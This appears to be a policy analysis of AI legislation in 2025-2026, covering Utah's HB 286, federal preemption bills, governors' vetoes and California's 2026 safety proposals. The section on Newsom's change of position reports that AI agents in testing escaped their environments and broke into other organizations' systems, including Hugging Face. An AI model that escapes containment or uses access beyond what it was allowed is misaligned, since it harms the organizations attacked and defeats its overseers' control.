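Republican Doug Fiefia introduced HB 286 in Utah's House in January 2026. The bill resembled California's SB 53 and used the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. Large developers would have had to publish a safety plan and report safety incidents to the state within 15 days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Whistleblowers could have sued employers who punished them.

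Unlike California's law, Fiefia's bill would have required developers of chatbots with a million monthly users to have a child protection plan if minors were likely to use them. He presented the whole bill as a way to protect both children and the public, and claimed in Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public* that 90 percent of Utah voters supported it. In the House, he told the story of Adam, a teenager who died by suicide after using a chatbot.

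A Utah House committee unanimously approved HB 286. On 12 February the White House sent a memo opposing the bill to Kirk Cullimore, the Republican majority leader of the state Senate, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) first reported. The one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), calls the measure "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda" and gives no reasons.

Days later, House Majority Leader Casey Snider moved to "circle" the bill, which sets it aside without a vote, and it never came back. Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Schultz promised to keep studying the bill and said he understood the administration's concerns. Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill died in the Senate, but both Utah Public Radio and News From The States report that it stopped on the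 House floor.

Some conservatives felt betrayed. An opinion article in Deseret News (2026) argued that the White House had promised not to use its new powers against child safety rules, and then chose a reliably Republican state as its first target. The complaint is only partly fair, because the exemption concerned what the White House would ask Congress to override, and most of HB 286 dealt with frontier models, not children. News From The States reported that a separate Utah bill on companion chatbots was still advancing quickly while HB 286 sat on the House floor, so the administration seems to have objected to HB 286's frontier-model provisions.

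This is the best available evidence that the president's position can decide a bill's fate. Republicans in committee had been satisfied with the sponsor, the duties and the framing, and the memo was the main known change before the bill stalled. But companies may also have lobbied House leaders in private, and a unanimous committee vote does not guarantee a majority on the floor.

After opposing the White House, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator, Dan McCay, in a Republican primary on 23 June 2026, by 69.5 percent to 30.5. Voters had other reasons to choose between the two men, but the result gives Utah's Republicans little cause to fear that regulating AI will lose them votes.

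### Florida's governor and House

Florida's Republicans fought among themselves over AI. In December 2025 Governor Ron DeSantis proposed an AI "bill of rights" that would give parents control over children's use of chatbots, require companies to tell people when they are talking to AI, and stop insurers from relying on AI alone to deny claims. He also wanted to let local governments refuse data centers. He argued publicly that an executive order could not override state law.

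The state Senate passed a bill based on the proposal, but the House did not take it up before the regular session ended in March 2026. The House speaker, Daniel Perez, preferred to leave AI to the federal government. Republicans controlled both chambers, so the disagreement was within the party.

The duties in DeSantis's plan were not especially heavy either. The plan dealt mostly with children, insurance and notice, and other Republican states passed laws on those subjects the same year. Deference to Washington is a more likely explanation, but this case is weaker evidence for it than Utah's because DeSantis and Perez had fought over many other subjects, and the House had its own reasons to deny the governor a victory.

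### Preemption in Congress in 2026

Since the order, members of Congress have proposed replacing state laws with federal requirements rather than just banning them. The table lists the main preemption attempts since 2025.

| Proposal | Effect on state AI laws | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium in the budget bill, 2025 | Ten-year ban, later a condition on a $500 million fund | Senate removed it 99–1 |
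| Cruz–Blackburn compromise, 2025 | Five-year ban with exemptions | Cruz withdrew it |
| Defense bill, late 2025 | Preemption | Congress left it out |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Lawsuits and conditions on broadband money | Signed; states keep passing laws |
| Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | Three-year freeze on laws about AI development | No floor vote |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | No state duties on developers for risk transparency, audits or incident reports | No floor vote |

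Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the June draft together. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, signed a letter against the draft's three-year freeze. They feared that technology companies would use the freeze in court to get many kinds of state laws struck down.

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) followed on 23 July, sponsored by Obernolte and cosponsored by Trahan and Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, among others. Its requirements include risk-management frameworks, incident reports and independent audits (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

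A Republican thus sponsored the kind of audit that California dropped in 2025. Obernolte and his Republican cosponsors want Congress to set safety duties for the whole country, and evidently do not object to the duties themselves. Under Section 9(b) of the bill, states could no longer impose the core duties of SB 53, SB 315 or Utah's HB 286, though they could keep rules that protect minors.

The sponsors' remaining disagreement is whether federal law should be a ceiling, which stops states from adding stricter rules, or a floor, which lets them. If Congress required incident reports within 15 days, for example, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline only under a floor. Trahan published an outline on 19 November that would let more protective state laws stand. Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has said she opposes preemption if the federal standard is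 weak. For companies and for Republicans who want a single set of rules, a floor removes much of the benefit of a federal law.

None of this had reached a vote in the full House by the fall. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that one of the eleven would impose transparency, incident-reporting and audit duties on developers of advanced AI. According to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026), some House Democrats asked the speaker in September to delay the recess until Congress passed safeguards, but he did not.

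Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in the November elections and take over in January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects that this could bring a federal standard but will not end the variety of state laws. Trump can veto bills until January 2029, so a federal law needs either his consent or a two-thirds majority in each chamber, which would require many Republican votes.

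### The Republican split

Trump and his allies in Congress think regulation would slow American companies and help China. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September 2026 that AI companies could regulate themselves, and that a pause would make the country lose its lead. Trump called the alarm over AI a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

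Trump objects more to rules that states or Congress would write and courts could enforce than to control by the president. In the same post, he boasted of "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, and Brennen notes that his administration has restricted or delayed the release of some advanced models on national security grounds.

The Republicans who disagree with him have different reasons, and not all of them want frontier laws. Blackburn is mainly concerned about children, along with musicians and other artists whose work AI can copy. Governors such as Sanders defend the right of states to regulate. Josh Hawley, a Missouri senator, worries about jobs and has a bill with Democrat Mark Warner that would make companies report layoffs due to AI. He and Democrat Richard Blumenthal want the Energy Department to test advanced models for dangers including loss of human control.

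Because these Republicans have different reasons for opposing a ban on state laws, they can block one more easily than they can pass a safety law. Blackburn, Sanders and Hawley could all oppose the moratorium without agreeing on what states should do. Some would accept preemption in another form. Hayden does not object to a narrow version, and he cites as an example a draft by Blackburn that would let states add stronger protections for children and consumers.

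Tillis fits neither camp. He cast the only vote to keep the moratorium in 2025, yet a year later he rejected Trump's claim that the danger was a hoax. He wants companies to design the rules and Congress to write some of them into law. Utah Governor Spencer Cox also moved closer to the safety camp that September, when he called on Congress to require safety reports and protect whistleblowers (Gehrke, 2026, *As Trump bashes AI guardrails, Utah governor calls for whistleblower protection*). Other Republican governors made similar appeals.

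### A ban on superintelligence

The strongest duty proposed in Congress comes from the left. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, an independent who sits with the Democrats, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw AI that far exceeds human abilities and systems with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The libertarian magazine Reason argued in November that the bill would criminalize AI that already exists.

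Fear of AI is more bipartisan than support for this bill. On 15 September, Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, both appeared at the Pro-Human AI Assembly in Washington. But the bill's two lead sponsors are both on the left, and it has not become law. The department it would create would also offend Republicans who dislike any growth in government, including many who fear AI. In November, Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

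A bill with strong controls can still attract sponsors from both parties. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, have a bill that would require powerful models to have a "kill switch" and let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut models down. SB 1047 had a milder shutdown requirement, but only two Republicans in the California Assembly voted for it. Lieu and Moran's bill treats AI as a security threat and gives the new power to an existing department, which may appeal more to Republicans. One Republican sponsor is weak evidence of wider support, though, and neither this bill nor the ban has had a floor vote.

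### Party, duties or the president's position

The table sets out how the four state proposals fared.

| Proposal | Sponsor or author | Main duties on private companies | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia HB 2094 | Democrat | Guard against discrimination by high-risk systems | Passed on party lines; Republican governor vetoed it |
| Texas HB 149 | Republican | Avoid specified intentional misuse | Passed by consensus; in force |
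| Utah HB 286 | Republican | Safety and child protection plans, incident reports | Unanimous in committee; House leaders shelved it |
| Florida's "bill of rights" | Republican | Parental controls, notice, limits on insurers | Senate passed a bill; House did not take it up in the regular session |

Party affiliation explains the outcome of the Virginia bill well, but not the outcomes of the other three. Republicans sponsored all three, and other Republicans stopped the ones in Utah and Florida. In the Illinois House, every Republican who voted on SB 315 supported it, a frontier AI law which is stricter than Utah's bill.

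Texas's bill passed and Virginia's failed because of the strength and kind of duties each imposed. Capriglione had a Republican majority in Texas from the start, but he could not pass a Colorado-style bill until he removed the duty to look for discrimination. The strength of the duties does not explain why HB 286 failed in Utah, because the bill did not require audits or ban unsafe releases, and California already required companies to do most of the same things.

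Loyalty to the president fits Utah best as an explanation, but it can't explain the votes in Illinois or Colorado, where Republicans supported regulation in May 2026, five months after Trump's order. They were in the minority, so their votes could not decide whether the bills passed, and the White House had less reason to press them. Where Republicans hold the majority, their leaders can keep a bill from reaching a vote, which spares members a choice between the president and a popular measure.

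Most likely, the duties a bill imposes decide how Republicans vote once it reaches the floor, while the president's position influences whether Republican leaders let it get there. If so, roll calls overstate Republican support for frontier laws, because the votes come mostly from states where Republicans cannot block those laws. This account rests on little evidence, since Utah is the only well-documented case of direct White House pressure on a single state bill. A second case may soon follow if Fiefia, who joins the Utah Senate in January 2027, brings back a frontier bill. His colleagues would then have to decide on it while their governor is asking Congress for much the same duties.

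## Why governors veto bills that pass almost unanimously

Utah's Republican leaders stopped a frontier AI bill before the full House could vote on it. In states under Democratic control, legislators more often pass AI bills and leave it to the governor to reject them. On 20 November 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed a New York bill that would have made AI companies warn users that their systems' output may be inaccurate. The legislature had passed it almost unanimously (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*).

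### Why a yes vote costs little

Legislators who expect the governor to make the real decision can vote for a bill they have doubts about. The bill's supporters will remember the yes vote, while its opponents can still hope for a veto. Voting no is riskier, especially for members of the majority party, who need the sponsor's support for their own bills.

Legislators seldom admit to reasoning this way, so it is hard to measure how often they do. A yes vote also sometimes carries political risk, which is probably why so many Assembly Democrats did not vote for SB 1047. The reasoning applies best to bills that few people outside the capitol follow, such as New York's one-sentence warning.

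Vetoes are also more likely when legislators misjudge what the executive will accept, political scientist Charles Cameron argues in *Veto Bargaining* (2000), a study of American presidents. If legislators knew exactly what the executive would accept, they would have little reason to send anything else. After a veto, legislators often return with a milder bill. This fits SB 1047, on which Gavin Newsom took no public position before it passed, and its milder successor, SB 53.

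Companies can also block a bill more easily once the bill reaches the governor. To defeat SB 1047 on the Assembly floor, opponents would have had to win over eight of the 48 members who voted for it, but for a veto they had to persuade only Newsom. Governors have more reason than most legislators to listen, because voters hold them responsible for the whole state's economy and their agencies have to carry out the law.

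In California the governor must accept or reject the whole bill, so one serious flaw can be enough for a veto. New York's governor can ask for changes in exchange for her signature, as Hochul did with the RAISE Act.

### Why legislatures rarely override

New York, like California, requires two thirds of the members of each chamber to override a veto.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Votes needed | 54 of 80 in the Assembly, 27 of 40 in the Senate | 100 of 150 in the Assembly, 42 of 63 in the Senate |
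| When most vetoes come | September or October, after the year's session | Any time up to the end of December |
| Last notable overrides | Around 1980, under Jerry Brown | 2003 and 2006, under George Pataki, mainly over budgets |

Newsom vetoed roughly one in seven of the bills that reached him in 2024 and 2025, more than 300 in all. The legislature overrode none of those vetoes, even though Democrats held more than two thirds of the seats in both chambers and could have overridden him without Republican votes.

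Legislators who voted for a bill may not vote to override its veto. Members of the governor's party would have to publicly defeat their own leader, who will soon decide whether to sign their other bills. Legislators who voted yes because they expected a veto have no reason to take that risk. In New York, the overrides under Governor Pataki, a Republican, succeeded because the Democratic Assembly and the Republican Senate both wanted to protect their own budget.

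Timing makes overrides even harder. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 a month after legislators had gone home and five weeks before an election. California allows an override vote at that point, but members would have had to interrupt their campaigns to return to Sacramento. Hochul issued her veto six weeks before the end of New York's two-year legislative term, when unfinished bills expire, so the sponsors will have to introduce a new bill in January.

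A lopsided vote can still give legislators leverage with the governor, who may prefer amendments to a veto that looks unpopular. It protects the bill much less once the governor has decided to veto it.

### New York's accuracy warnings

The New York bill was a response to false sexual harassment allegations that Meta's AI generated against several state lawmakers in 2024. Two of them, Assembly member Clyde Vanel and state senator Kirsten Gonzalez, both Democrats, sponsored the bill. It would have required the owner, operator or licensee of a generative AI system to display a clear notice that its output "may be inaccurate". ChatGPT already had such a notice. Grok had one in its terms of service, but not on the screen where people type their questions.

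Hochul objected that the bill took an "inflexible one-size-fits-all approach". It would have covered artistic and expressive material that nobody expects to be factual, so she thought it might violate constitutional free speech protections.

This objection has some force. American courts generally let governments require businesses to give customers plain factual information, and few people would dispute that a chatbot can make mistakes. But the same notice makes little sense on a tool that writes fiction or draws fantasy creatures, and a court might see less justification for requiring it there.

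However, an exception for artistic tools looks like an easy fix. Hochul accepted the RAISE Act after replacing nearly all of its text, so she could have asked for a much smaller change here. Either the two sides could not agree on a change or she did not want the law enough to negotiate. Vanel thought he had already worked out flexible wording with the industry, and he hopes to reach a compromise with the governor in 2027.

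Trade groups representing OpenAI, Meta and other technology companies lobbied against the bill and warned in a letter that it might be unconstitutional. Campbell found in state records that Netflix and the Motion Picture Association had also lobbied Hochul about it. Hochul's concern for artistic content matches the film industry's interests, and her constitutional argument matches the one in the technology groups' letter. This doesn't prove that lobbying caused the veto, because her own lawyers could have noticed the same problem.

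Hochul has sometimes acted against the industry. Earlier in 2026 she imposed a temporary moratorium on large data centers and campaigned on it. By late November she had not decided whether to sign a stricter moratorium that the legislature had passed and technology companies strongly opposed. A governor can usually change or end her own moratorium without asking legislators, so it commits her less than a law would.

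### California's two chatbot bills

In 2025 California's legislature sent Newsom two bills on companion chatbots, and on 13 October he signed one and vetoed the other. Both had passed by wide margins, so the vote counts were little help in predicting which one he would sign.

The vetoed bill, AB 1064 by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harms, including encouraging self-harm, violence or eating disorders, and engaging in sexually explicit conversation. A company that knew its safeguards sometimes failed in long conversations might have had to keep minors off the product until it fixed them.

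Newsom wrote that he supported the bill's goal but that its restrictions were so broad that they could unintentionally ban minors from using these products altogether. He argued that teenagers need to learn to use AI safely. The risk of a ban was real, because no developer can guarantee that a language model will never produce harmful text. Supporters could reply that this is a reason to keep such a product away from children, as the state would with a dangerous toy, so the two sides disagreed more about whether a ban would be bad than about whether the bill would cause one.

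SB 243, by state senator Steve Padilla, lets companies keep offering the chatbots. Companies must tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person could be misled, and maintain and publish a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts. If they know a user is a minor, they must also take measures to prevent sexually explicit images and remind the user to take breaks. Common Sense Media, which had sponsored AB 1064, withdrew its support for SB 243 after late amendments weakened it.

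SB 243 was milder, but it still lets people harmed by a violation sue for damages, a right that business leaders in Colorado fought hard to keep out of their state's law.

### What the signed alternatives had in common

The next table compares the governors' objections with what they were willing to sign.

| Vetoed bill | Main objection | Closest bill the same governor signed |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Strict rules for large models, however people use them | SB 53: published safety frameworks and incident reports |
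| AB 1064, California, 2025 | Possible ban on chatbots for minors | SB 243: notices, a suicide protocol and protections for minors |
| Accuracy warnings, New York, 2026 | One rule for all generative AI, including artistic tools | None so far |

In all three cases the governor endorsed the bill's aim but called the bill too broad. A governor can make this objection to almost any bill, and it keeps the governor on good terms with people who care about the problem. The bills a governor signs afterward are therefore a better guide to the real objection than the veto message.

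SB 53 and SB 243 require companies to publish plans, warn people and report problems, but not to prove that a product is safe before offering it. Hochul's rewrite of the RAISE Act followed the same pattern by deleting the ban on unsafe releases.

But mild duties evidently do not guarantee a signature. The vetoed accuracy-warning bill required less than either California law, and it also left companies free to release whatever they liked. The industry had dropped much of its opposition to the signed bills before they reached the governor, whereas trade groups fought the warning requirement to the end. Industry opposition therefore fits all three cases somewhat better, though a badly drafted bill could provoke both the lobbying and the veto.

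Governor Youngkin's veto in Virginia is easier to explain than Newsom's and Hochul's. He was a Republican rejecting a bill that had passed on party lines, while they vetoed bills that their own party had written.

### Newsom changes his mind

Two years after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked for advice on reviving some of the bill's main requirements. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later called this a "warning shot", according to Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026). Agents from Anthropic had also escaped their test environments and attacked other organizations' systems. In early September, a researcher resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for slower development.

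On 18 September Newsom signed an executive order. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites these attacks, some of which went unnoticed for months, and apparent attempts by individuals to make biological weapons with AI. It gave state agencies until 16 November to recommend how the law might:

- place independent evaluators inside the laboratories of large developers
- have outsiders verify the companies' safety frameworks and risk assessments
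- require a "kill switch" for frontier models and regular checks that it works
- make companies report incidents in which they lose control of a model

The order imposed none of these duties on companies. It did set deadlines for implementing two laws Newsom had just signed, SB 813 on voluntary outside assessments and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, points out that AB 1405 does not require developers to hire an auditor either. Under SB 813, a court may consider an audit if someone later sues the developer, but the audit does not settle whether the developer is liable.

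The agencies' 85-page report appeared on 18 November. None of the three experts who had led Newsom's earlier working group were among its four outside advisers. The table compares the report's proposals, as described by Newsweek and the governor's office, with Wiener's two bills.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 | Recommendations of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety standard | Reasonable care | Each developer's own framework | Baseline standards set by the state for all AI developers |
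| Outside checks | Yearly audit | None required | Independent testing during training, development and deployment |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down models it controls | No duty | Verified shutdown plans, and state power to order a shutdown in an emergency |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 48 hours for most, 24 for imminent catastrophic risks |
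| AI that improves itself | No specific limit | No specific limit | State power to cap its development and use |

The recommendations go well beyond SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed. SB 1047 left it to a developer or a court to shut down a model, while the new plan would let state officials order a shutdown. The plan would also cover all developers, which addresses Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 ignored smaller ones but could lead start-ups to oppose it again.

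Under the proposed limit on self-improvement, the state would have the power to impose a cap but would not use it until automated AI research created a material risk of catastrophe. AI Special Session's *Newsom*, the website of a campaign for faster action, quotes the report: "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately." The campaign wants the cap to start at once.

*Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) attributes Newsom's change of position to growing public alarm. The timing supports this, because he signed SB 53 without an audit requirement in 2025 and did not call for one when Illinois enacted its law in July 2026. But he is also a likely presidential candidate in 2028, and supporting outside monitoring had become much safer for him than it was in 2024, since some industry leaders were asking for it by September 2026.

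### No special session so far

Newsom suggested in September that he might call a special session of the legislature on AI. A California governor can call a special session and choose the subjects legislators may consider, but he cannot make them pass anything. Newsom's influence over them was already fading. In the last days of the regular session in August, the legislature resisted the kind of last-minute demands that had worked for him in earlier years (Miller 2026, *Why a signature Newsom power move flopped in the last days*).

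Newsom had not called a session by 1 December. That day he said he would issue another executive order the following week so that agencies could start preparing for laws he expected to pass within months. Four legislators had drafted bills based on the report. Wolffe (2026) reports in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* that his successor, Xavier Becerra, is now more likely than Newsom to call a session. Becerra, a Democrat who takes office in January 2027, has promised to work quickly with the legislature on standards, independent verification, incident reporting and "real shutdown authority".

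On 7 December, the day the new legislature met, a state senator introduced a package that includes safety standards, emergency shutdown plans and a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senator introduces 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). The moratorium goes further than Newsom's report, which advised against an immediate cap.

A special session would speed these bills up, though by less than some reports imply. Wolffe writes that laws passed in one could take effect immediately, but the state constitution requires an urgency clause and a two-thirds vote in each chamber for that. Other special-session laws take effect on the 91st day after the session ends, while an ordinary bill passed in the 2027 regular session would normally wait until January 2028. SB 53 won more than two thirds in both chambers, so an urgency bill is possible, but hesitant members would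 find a moratorium or a state shutdown power harder to support.

### Will the change outlast the alarm?

The economist Anthony Downs argued in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972) that public alarm about a problem usually fades once people realize what solving it would cost. The agencies and programs that governments create during the alarm tend to outlast it. Alarm about AI has already been through one such decline. In 2023, open letters from researchers and a British summit drew attention to catastrophic risk, but by early 2025 many governments were talking mainly about investment and competition.

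Unlike the warnings of 2023, which were mostly predictions, those of 2026 followed actual break-ins. Attention has lasted several months so far. California legislators were still questioning AI executives in late October (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*). In November, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and that lawsuit can continue even if voters lose interest.

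OpenAI and Anthropic had already supported compulsory audits in Illinois in the spring, and the summer's attacks reinforced this shift. Both now say they will accept outside monitoring in general. These positions make it harder for them to argue that audits are unworkable, but they could still oppose a particular bill.

Alarm about AI agents escaping control has not made governors willing to sign every AI bill. Hochul vetoed the bill on accuracy warnings two days after Newsom published his report. That bill was unrelated to this risk, which suggests that incidents mainly help bills that address the same danger.

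Newsom's proposals are only moderate evidence of a lasting change, because a governor about to leave office can recommend strict rules without having to enforce them or answer to the companies they affect. Legislators are in a similar position when they vote for a bill they expect him to veto. Becerra will have to enforce any rules he approves and answer to those companies. If public attention faded before he signed anything, California would have a system for approving auditors but still no law requiring a frontier developer to hire one.
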